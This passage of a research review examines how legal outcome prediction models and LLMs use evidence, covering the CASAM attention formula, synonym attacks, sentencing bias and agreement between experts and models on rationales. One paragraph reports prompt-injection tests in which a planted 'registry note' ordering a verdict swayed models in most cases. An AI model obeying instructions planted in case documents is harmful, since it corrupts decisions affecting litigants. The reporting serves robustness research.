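This procedure uses no legal knowledge. From the facts of the Tran case, an extraction tool could produce "Mr Tran / was represented by / a lawyer". Because this statement is grammatical, it would count as causal under the table, yet it is the strongest known shortcut in the 2019 dataset. The procedure can remove only repetition and some function words. Chen and colleagues concede that their tools separate C from N imprecisely, but better tools would not solve the problem, because a grammatical relation between two words doesn't make them legally relevant.

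### What the attention formula does

The same team gives the formula for CASAM in a later conference paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*. In an ordinary transformer, each pair of words has a score S, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns a word's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. CASAM changes the scores first:

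S′ = αS + (1 − α) S ⊙ A

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. For a pair that the graph marks as causal, A is 1 and the score stays the same. For any other pair, A is 0 and the score shrinks to αS, where α is between 0 and 1.

Shrinking a positive score lowers the attention weight, as intended. But shrinking a negative score moves it up towards zero, which raises the weight. Suppose a word can attend to only two words, a "causal" one with a score of 1 and a "non-causal" one. The weight of the non-causal word is then:

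| Original score of the non-causal word | Ordinary attention | CASAM, α = 0.5 | CASAM, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| −2 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

In the second row, the model had already learned to give the non-causal word little weight, and CASAM increases that weight. The usual way to block a pair is to set its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. CASAM's formula does not block non-causal information, but its effect on the finished model is uncertain because a model trained with it can partly adapt by learning different scores.

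Chen and colleagues' advice on choosing α also seems backwards. They recommend a higher α when the extraction tool is more accurate, but when α is 1 the formula reduces to ordinary attention and doesn't use the tool's output.

### Better scores, and a claim that the table contradicts

CASAM did score higher than LEGAL-BERT in the 2024 paper:

| Task | LEGAL-BERT, micro-F1 / macro-F1 | CASAM, micro-F1 / macro-F1 | Gain in the table | Gain in the text |
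|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article-violation | 72.3 / 66.0 | 73.8 / 68.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 3.8 / 4.5 |
| Allegation | 80.6 / 75.2 | 81.4 / 76.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.3 |

The larger gains in the text correspond to subtracting the LEGAL-BERT scores published in LexGLUE. The gains in the table are a fairer comparison because they use LEGAL-BERT scores from the team's own runs. Even the largest gain in the table, 2.5 points, is uncertain, given how much LEGAL-BERT's score varied with the random seed in the runs of El Kacemi and colleagues.

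It is also unclear whether the attention formula produced these gains. The system uses a second LEGAL-BERT encoder to read the extracted statements alongside the original facts, so it also has more parameters and a condensed version of a long text. A test of the formula alone would keep the second encoder and restore ordinary attention. The paper's "w/o causal attention" row has the same six scores as plain LEGAL-BERT, so that run probably leaves out the second encoder too. A control with a randomly filled table A would also have been useful.

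Chen and colleagues tested robustness with eight small alterations, such as masking one word, one article or one punctuation mark, or removing a paragraph number. In the 2022 paper, they write that irrelevant changes led LEGAL-BERT to alter "at least 14.40% of its judgments", but the rates in their table are much lower. Depending on the alteration, LEGAL-BERT changed between 0.17% and 0.34% of its predictions on the article-violation task and between 0.19% and 0.47% on the allegation task.

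The 2024 paper replaces the claim with "at most 11.27%". This figure matches the table, but it comes from masking any single word in LEDGAR, a dataset of contract clauses sorted by subject. Chen and colleagues point out that masking a word like "vegetables" can make a clause about agriculture hard for a person to classify. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant changes, and no evidence about court judgments.

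CASAM had little room to improve on LEGAL-BERT in the court tasks. When the researchers masked any single word, LEGAL-BERT changed 0.34% of its predictions on the article-violation task and CASAM changed 0.25%. Longformer changed 18% under the same test, so some transformers react strongly to trivial edits.

LEGAL-BERT could be stable and still use shortcuts, because a cue spread over several words, like the opening formula of inadmissible cases, remains when any one of them is masked. Chen and colleagues also examined which words most influenced the models, and report that CASAM relied less on function words and more on content words. Their chart for the article-violation task includes "detention" and "search", but also "Ankara" and "Vilnius". They count such content words as causal information, although a city's name mainly reveals the respondent state.

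### Training on altered texts

Raj and Devi's synonym training is the most direct way to make a model robust. They choose which words to replace by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence drops. They keep a replacement only if the text remains similar enough to the original, according to a separate language model. After three rounds of ordinary training, the model trains for seven more on a mixture of original and altered texts. For comparison, they also tried training on back-translations, which are texts machine-translated into French and back into English.

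These are the accuracies on the any-violation task for LEGAL-BERT, which read only the last 512 tokens of each case, and for a hierarchical model that read the whole text:

| Training | Test texts | LEGAL-BERT | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary | Altered | 36.3% | 39.2% |
| With back-translations | Altered | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| With altered texts | Original | 82.0% | 83.7% |
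| With altered texts | Altered | 64.1% | 69.3% |

Training on altered texts recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, with little or no loss on the original texts. The pattern was similar for the Supreme Court of India, where the hierarchical model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 37.2% under attack and reached 58.3% after the additional training. Raj and Devi do not specify whether they searched for new weaknesses in the retrained models or used the easier test of reusing altered texts that had fooled the original models.

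Giving the same answer when words are replaced with synonyms is not evidence of legal reasoning. A program that always answers "violation" would also pass this test. Training on synonyms could even push a model towards cues that the replacements do not change, such as text length.

Conversely, a changed prediction may be correct. Swapping "failed" for "faulted" only makes a sentence ungrammatical, but another substitution might turn "beaten" into "defeated", which would remove the strongest evidence under Article 3. The similarity check covers the whole text, so it would probably miss such a change in a judgment of 2,000 words. A good test would therefore include some edits that should change the outcome and some that should not.

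### Do large language models ignore irrelevant facts?

Prompted language models have not been fine-tuned on a dataset like the 2019 one, so they have had less opportunity to learn its particular shortcuts. They may still react to facts that should not matter. *LLMs on Trial* tests this in the same way as the Swiss experiment with lower-court names, but on a much larger scale. It takes 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changes one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. These details have 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions. The study leaves out combinations in which the detail matters legally, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

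Across 15 models, changing one irrelevant detail altered the output in more than 15% of the judgments on average, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. The output was mainly the length of a prison sentence in months, so a change could be as small as one month. Some of the changes were noise, because language models can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting.

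The researchers therefore also checked whether the sentences changed consistently in one direction. For each detail, they ran a regression comparing versions of the same judgment, then counted the statistically significant effects. With 96 comparisons per model and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about five. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more. When the defendant's sex had an effect, models generally treated women more leniently. When household registration had an effect, they tended to give rural defendants longer sentences. Both patterns resemble findings about human judges, and models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed more bias. One would expect this if the models had partly learned to predict judges' decisions, including the effects of judges' biases.

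Newer models were no less biased than older ones in this sample. But most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open-weight models the facts of European Court cases from LexGLUE and asked whether the Court had found a violation of Article 8. Rewording the question without changing its meaning reversed the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, which is a useful measure of noise. Each model saw only 30 cases, so an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 37%. Still, an experiment that changes an irrelevant fact and finds 15% of verdicts reversed would need a comparison with plain rewording before anyone could attribute the reversals to that fact.

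The models were much easier to sway with an instruction. When Sadhu and colleagues inserted a fake "registry note" ordering a finding of violation into the facts, five models complied in 73% to 96% of cases. Those cases include some where a model would have found a violation anyway, so the note changed a smaller share of verdicts.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, tested both kinds of edit with GPT-5.2, which had to list the statutes that apply to a Chinese criminal case. Some edits changed a decisive fact, for example by making an intentional act negligent. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes afterwards. When an edit should have made no difference, its list stayed the same only 5.7% of the time.

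This second figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from deliberate attacks, such as misleading references to inapplicable statutes or instructions to reach a certain verdict. Everyday irrelevant facts would probably have a much smaller effect. The formula that Chen, Cai and colleagues use also counts adding or dropping a single statute as a change. The figure still matters when interpreting the 0.74, because a model that changes its answer easily will often do so when it should. The score for correct statutes is better evidence that GPT-5.2 identified what had changed.

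Chen, Cai and colleagues also built LexGuard, a system that takes the final decision away from the language model. Two copies of the model, acting as prosecutor and defence, extract facts and propose statutes. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet each statute's formal conditions, so a fact that matches no condition should have no influence. LexGuard scored 0.84 for changing its answer and 0.77 for the correct statutes. Under attack, its list of statutes stayed the same 26% of the time. This is better than GPT-5.2 alone but still low, because the language model can give the logic program the wrong facts. The system covers only written statutes. Much of the European Court's work involves applying broad terms like "degrading treatment" in light of earlier cases, which is much harder to express as formal conditions.

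Emotional appeals can matter too. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated jurors with language models and found that their early impressions persisted and that a defendant's statement could help or harm the defence. The simulated trials had no cross-examination or discussion among jurors, either of which might correct a first impression.

Researchers can also ask a prompted model to choose its evidence, much as the 2021 classifier did. Raina and colleagues told their models to use only information relevant to Article 10 and to cite the numbered paragraphs behind each step. But a prompted model still has access to the paragraphs it doesn't cite, whereas the 2021 classifier multiplies the paragraphs it rejects by zero.

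Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models' verdicts depend on such citations. Across their four datasets, the models named the correct legal authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. But when the question about the same European Court facts was changed from Article 8 to Article 3, the six models in that comparison changed their verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the Court may have found both articles violated or neither. However, some of the changes were noise, because rewording the question alone reversed up to 23% of verdicts. A model can therefore cite the right article, and presumably the right paragraph, without its verdict depending on it.

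## Why do models and legal experts still point to different passages?

In the 2022 study, fewer than half of the paragraphs that most influenced the fully deconfounded model were ones an expert had marked. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts a violation of Article 3 for Ms K. An explanation method highlights the paragraph about her nationality and job, while a lawyer marks the beating. This mismatch could have four causes:

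- **The classifier uses the wrong evidence.** Something in the background paragraph tends to accompany violations, and the classifier learned to rely on it.
- **The explanation method misreports the classifier.** The prediction depended on the beating, but the method gave high scores to other words.
- **Lawyers disagree.** A different lawyer might have marked the prosecutor's decision to close the file instead.
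- **The facts do not settle the outcome.** The Court may have relied on an earlier judgment, or on an argument that the facts section leaves out.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If disagreement among lawyers were the only one, a model would agree with a lawyer about as much as two lawyers agree with each other.

### How closely two lawyers agree

*From Dissonance to Insights* provides this standard. Two specialists in human rights law, one a former case lawyer at the Court and the other a former trainee there, read the facts of 40 cases and the list of articles allegedly violated. For each of the 76 case-article pairs, they predicted whether the Court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The 2022 comparison used whole paragraphs, which makes agreement easier because two people can choose the same paragraph for different sentences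 in it.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the two lawyers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had marked as many words as they did, but at random. A κ of 1 means full agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose one lawyer marks 200 words of a 1,000-word text, another marks 150, and 65 words are marked by both. Both leave 715 words unmarked, so they agree on 780 words and pₒ is 0.78. By chance they would both mark 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the words and both leave 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% unmarked, so pₑ is 0.71. Kappa is therefore 0.07/0.29 = 0.24.

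The two experts had this same average, 0.24, with scores ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. One expert marked 485 words per pair and the other 373, in cases averaging 2,764 words.

Other legal annotation tasks produce similar figures. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two legally trained annotators judged whether passages of French court decisions applied an article without citing it. They agreed 66.6% of the time (κ = 0.33). Raw agreement was lower than the 78% in the example above, but kappa was higher because "yes" and "no" were about equally common, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

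### What lowers agreement between experts

The researchers compared the average kappa for pairs with and without certain properties:

| Property of the case-article pair | κ without it | κ with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's metadata omits the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.000008 |
| The allegation concerns Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| The judges were not unanimous | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
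| The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| The Court lists it as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
| Only one expert already knew the case | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.651 |

Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs (r = −0.27). After a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, only the results for omitted allegations and split votes remain significant. Even these are less certain than they look, because the tests treat pairs as independent when several can come from the same case.

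HUDOC tends to record only the main allegations, so the ones it omits are usually secondary. The experts asked for more detail about these, and about which part of Article 6 was at issue. An applicant who alleges an unfair trial may be objecting to a biased judge, the lack of a lawyer or years of delay, and different paragraphs are relevant to each objection. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the instructions rather than from different views of the law.

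The experts agreed more on the relevant text when they predicted different outcomes. (The paper's definition of this variable reverses its meaning. Under that definition, the experts would have predicted the same outcome in only about 15% of pairs, so the paper's discussion, which the table follows, is probably right.) The experts explained that they might choose the same facts but interpret them differently. For example, two lawyers could both mark the prosecutor's decision to close Ms K.'s file but disagree about whether the investigation was adequate.

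### Better predictions, same agreement with experts

The same study tested six models on the violation-given-allegation task. Three used only the facts and the list of alleged articles. The other three, called "article-aware", also received the text of one article and predicted whether the Court had found that article violated. They encoded the facts and the article separately, then used attention to relate each packet of facts to each packet of the article. The researchers calculated integrated gradients for each word, counted words scoring above a threshold as highlighted, and compared these with each expert's marks.

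| LEGAL-BERT version | κ with expert 1 | κ with expert 2 | "Micro-F1" | "Macro-F1" | Hard-macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.114 | 0.092 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 58.4 |
| Facts and article text | 0.115 | 0.093 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 61.4 |

The article text clearly improved prediction but left agreement with the experts unchanged. Across all six models, kappa stayed between 0.09 and 0.12, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. The micro-F1 and macro-F1 column labels are probably swapped, since a similar model in the 2022 study scored 77.4 in micro-F1 and 68.2 in macro-F1, but prediction improved either way.

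The article-aware models may have got more cases right without making better use of the facts, for instance by learning more about which articles the Court usually finds violated. Hard-macro-F1, which concentrates on disputed articles, rose by only three points, which is consistent with this explanation. But kappa would also stay flat if integrated gradients could not detect a real change in what the model used.

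El Kacemi and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on an explanation method. They gave LEGAL-BERT only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of each case, although about 80% of the cases were longer than 512 tokens. It averaged a macro-F1 of 67.0 on the article-violation task, compared with 64.0 for the LexGLUE version, which was given much longer texts. The higher score is probably due to their tuning a separate cut-off for each article. Still, a classifier evidently needs little of the text to do well on this task, so training does not force it to use a decisive passage in the middle.

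### Is 0.24 a ceiling?

It is mathematically possible for a model to agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, which here is a kappa (κ) of 0.24. In the example with 1,000 words, a model that marked exactly the 65 words both lawyers chose would have a κ of 0.44 with the first lawyer and 0.57 with the second.

The figure is better understood as what a third lawyer might score under the same instructions. The models score between two-fifths and half of that. Disagreement among lawyers can explain why no model comes near 1, but not why the models stay around 0.1.

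Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because lawyers mark continuous passages, whereas integrated gradients tend to pick out scattered words. Suppose a lawyer marks 200 of 1,000 words and the method highlights 40, half of them inside the lawyer's passages. That overlap is 2.5 times what would be expected by chance, yet κ is only 0.11. If all 40 were inside, κ would still be 0.29.

Repetition also lowers kappa. The experts had instructions to mark a repeated fact only once, usually where it first appears, unless the repetition itself mattered legally. A model that relies on the second description of a beating would get no credit. Overlap can also overstate agreement because, as the researchers point out, two experts can mark the same words for different reasons.

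More precise instructions would probably raise the standard. Kappa was already 0.28 for allegations that appeared in the metadata. Many datasets include only one set of marks, which hides the problem. In their Swiss study, Santosh and colleagues had legal experts agree on one set through discussion, and the researchers acknowledge that this may conceal real differences.

### Two methods that extract fragments

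Comparing a model's highlights with an expert's marks doesn't show whether a lawyer would find the highlighted passages convincing in themselves. Namazov and colleagues asked a lawyer this question. Using two methods, they extracted rationales from their LEGAL-BERT classifier, which was trained on their cleaned dataset and had an F1 of 0.77.

MaRC (masked rationale creation) learns a mask that gives each token a value between 0 and 1, where 0 replaces the token with an uninformative one and 1 keeps it. The method adjusts the mask until the classifier makes the same prediction from the kept text but not from the rest. Penalties discourage keeping too much text and choosing isolated words.

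Instance-specific rationale extraction (ISR) uses seven ways of scoring words, including attention weights, integrated gradients and random scores. For each case, it tries every scoring method with several passage lengths and keeps the method and length that select the text whose removal changes the prediction most. Namazov and colleagues set a minimum passage length of five tokens and allowed several passages per case.

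They then chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A, who knew the article and the outcome, read the facts and marked the passages that supported that outcome. Expert B saw only the passages that Expert A and the two methods had extracted. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

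Nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets failed both tests. Expert A's selections were far more sufficient, even though they totalled fewer tokens than MaRC's (3,959 against 5,183), so the methods did not fail because their selections were too short.

With ten cases and a single evaluator, these counts are imprecise. Nine failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%, and seven with a rate from 35% to 93%, so the difference between the methods is weak evidence that one is better. The sample also contains no case that the state won. Namazov and colleagues explain that the expert work cost thousands of euros.

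### Do the fragments discredit the classifier?

Expert B objected mainly that the passages made no sense. Many were broken snippets such as "stated that, based". In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a disputed flat in Moscow, 14 of the 25 fragments ISR returned contain a paragraph number, usually with the beginning of a date, as in ". 19 . on 16".

The numbers in these fragments recall the 2019 dataset, where classifiers relied heavily on paragraph numbers. But the new dataset has no inadmissible cases, so paragraph numbers should help much less in predicting the outcome. The scoring may instead favour the boundaries between sentences. In a transformer, the vector for a full stop also reflects the words around it, so it can carry information about the whole sentence. A high score for a full stop might therefore point to a relevant sentence, even though a lawyer reading the extracted fragment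 sees only the full stop, a number and part of a date.

For ISR, the extraction method is therefore at least as suspect as the classifier. Extending every fragment to a full sentence before showing it to Expert B would have better distinguished the two explanations.

MaRC's results are harder to explain by presentation alone, because its fragments preserved much of the classifier's confidence. The classifier could evidently use text that a lawyer could not. However, MaRC searches for any text that triggers the prediction, so it may find combinations of fragments that the classifier would not have relied on when given the full case.

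### Why the automatic scores disagree

Namazov and colleagues measured the faithfulness of each method, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model used, with the same confidence tests as for integrated gradients and two tests based on F1:

| Measure | Random passages | Attention weights | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence preserved by the passages alone (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
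| Confidence lost without the passages (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 with the passages alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 without the passages (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The first two rows use a blank text as the zero point. If the classifier's confidence is 0.9 with the full text, 0.7 with the passages alone and 0.5 with a blank text, the passages score 0.5 because they preserve half of the difference between the full and blank texts.

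MaRC scores best on both confidence measures, but its mask is optimised for almost exactly these quantities. ISR chooses passages by the effect of removing them, and it clearly beats chance only on the measure that also removes passages. These scores therefore show that each method does what it was designed to do, but they are weaker evidence that it reveals how the classifier normally works.

Attention weights appear no better than chance when measured by the model's confidence, but best of all when measured by its F1 on the passages alone. The two measures can differ because F1 depends only on the predicted label. A drop in confidence in a violation from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the label and F1 unchanged, while a much smaller drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label.

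The test that deletes words and retrains the classifier removes the same share of words for every method, so passage length does not affect the comparison. Attention weights did best, and ISR did better than MaRC, although MaRC did better than ISR on the confidence measures. But like any test that involves retraining, this one partly measures how well the remaining words can substitute for the removed ones.

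The table also shows that even removing random passages produces 0.45 on the second measure. The classifier was trained on complete judgments, so some of its lost confidence may come from the gaps in the text rather than the importance of the removed passages.

### Language models as judges of rationales

Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 judged the same 30 sets of passages, with and without examples of the expert's assessments. The highest agreement with the expert was a κ of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), for Llama on sufficiency without examples. Only two of the 18 kappas have an interval entirely above zero. With polished versions of the expert's comments as examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a κ of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency but only about 0.2 with the expert.

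These models are old by late-2026 standards. Raina and colleagues used newer ones (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) to rate how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned about European Court cases. The rank correlations between the models' ratings and the average ratings given by three law students were only 0.16 to 0.33, although the models' ratings agreed with one another more than the students' did.

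The students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.09, even though their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues attribute the low figure to the narrow range of the ratings, most of which were 4 or 5. A narrow range would also weaken the correlation between students and models, so the correlation may underestimate how well the newer models judge.

Automatic comparison with reference texts has a similar problem. In *Vichara* (2026), which generates explanations for predicted outcomes of Indian appeals, Qwen2.5-7B scored better on automatic metrics, but three practising advocates preferred the explanations from GPT-4o-mini.

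### Do the facts settle the outcome?

Judges in the LexGLUE cases rarely disagreed, which suggests that the facts did not leave many outcomes open. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (T.Y.S.S. Xu et al., 2024) collected the votes for the dataset's 11,000 cases. About 7% of the 17,604 case-article pairs had a split vote, and in seven-judge chambers, about 60% of split votes had a single dissenter.

A hierarchical LEGAL-BERT scored lower on split votes than on unanimous ones, with a hard-macro-F1 of 53.7 against 69.3. But only 112 of the 1,575 test pairs involved split votes, so leaving them out would raise the overall score only from 68.0 to 69.3. Most of the model's errors occur in cases where the judges agreed.

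Xu and colleagues found somewhat more disagreement among judges in cases against states that rank high on a democracy index. They report a similar effect for vulnerable applicants, with a p-value of 0.006, but their t-value of −1.89 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06.

Even a unanimous judgment may depend on information outside the facts section, because the judges also have the parties' arguments and the earlier case law. Raina and colleagues give the example of *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which concerned a restriction on printed material sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4's output discussed at length whether the restriction had been lawful and leaned towards "no". The Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because the parties did not dispute it, a point that does not appear in the facts section. A lawyer reading only the facts could likewise mark paragraphs about lawfulness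 that did not affect the outcome.

### Precedents instead of passages

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, make a more fundamental objection to highlighting facts. Lawyers and judges justify a decision by relating its facts to earlier decisions, so even a perfect selection of facts would not explain how those facts lead to the result.

They looked instead for the earlier cases on which a classifier relies. The only precedents available to it are its training cases. The direct way to measure the importance of one training case is to remove it, retrain the classifier and check how the loss on a test case changes, but with over 8,000 training cases this would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

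influence(z, z′) = −g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(z′) are the gradients of the loss on training case z and test case z′, and H is the curvature of the training loss at the trained model's parameters. For a model with one parameter, gradients of 0.4 and 0.5 and a curvature of 2, the influence is −0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = −0.1. The negative sign means that weighting the training case slightly more would lower the loss on the test case, so the training case helps.

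Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with two sets of precedents: cases that the judges cited, and the much larger set of cases in which applicants had claimed violations of the same articles. They called a precedent "applied" if its outcome matched the new case and "distinguished" if it differed. These are the rank correlations for their simpler LEGAL-BERT classifier:

| Type of precedent | Cited by the judges | Same articles claimed |
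|---|---|---|
| Applied, violation | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Applied, no violation | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, violation | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, no violation | −0.002 | −0.023 |

The highest correlation, 0.180, is not good evidence of legal reasoning, because a classifier learns most from training cases about the same articles with the same outcome, whether or not a judge would consider them relevant.

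The correlations with cited cases are a better test, but they look weaker than they are because judges cite very few of the available cases. If judges cited 2,000 out of a million possible pairs, even a classifier that ranked every cited case above all the others would have a correlation of only about 0.08. A value of 0.013 is still low compared with that maximum.

As with the article-aware models, better prediction did not bring closer agreement. A second LEGAL-BERT classifier, which treated "no violation" and "not claimed" as separate answers, had a slightly higher F1 (0.68 against 0.67) but a lower correlation with precedents of all types (0.085 against 0.157). Influence scores are also approximations, so part of the mismatch could again come from an inaccurate explanation method.

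### Prompted models and the Court's own citations

A prompted language model can name the paragraphs it considers relevant, so researchers do not have to infer them from word scores. Raina and colleagues compared the paragraphs that GPT-5.4 cited with those the Court cited in its own reasoning. Among paragraphs included in the facts, the model found 81% to 86% of those the Court cited. It never cited a paragraph that did not exist. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case while the Court cited about 13, and the F1 between the two selections was only 0.51 to 0.53.

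The model's coverage was well above chance. If their paragraphs were as long as those in the two-expert dataset, these texts would have about 70 paragraphs, and 21 picked at random would include about 30% of the Court's. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between LEGAL-BERT's paragraph scores and the Court's citations. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 was instructed to cite evidence and had a list of the precedents in the Court's reasoning.

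GPT-5.4's citations were good, but its predictions were hardly more accurate than always answering "violation". The law students' ratings of its reasoning were almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right (r = 0.08). Finding the relevant facts may be easier than weighing them, since Raina and colleagues report that the model was weakest at weighing, for instance when judging whether a restriction was proportionate.

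Citations also do not prove that the model used the cited paragraphs, as the swapped-article experiment by Sadhu and colleagues suggests. The researchers also decoded the models' provisional verdicts, sentence by sentence, from their internal states. In 70% of cases, Qwen3-14B mentioned the relevant article again after its verdict had stabilised. This was the highest rate of any model, but Qwen3-14B's verdict also changed least often when the researchers asked about a different article.

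The Court's citations are also only a noisy substitute for a lawyer's marks, as the expert in the 2021 study found. The gap between models and legal experts has therefore been measured for fine-tuned encoders such as LEGAL-BERT, but its size for prompted models remains unknown.
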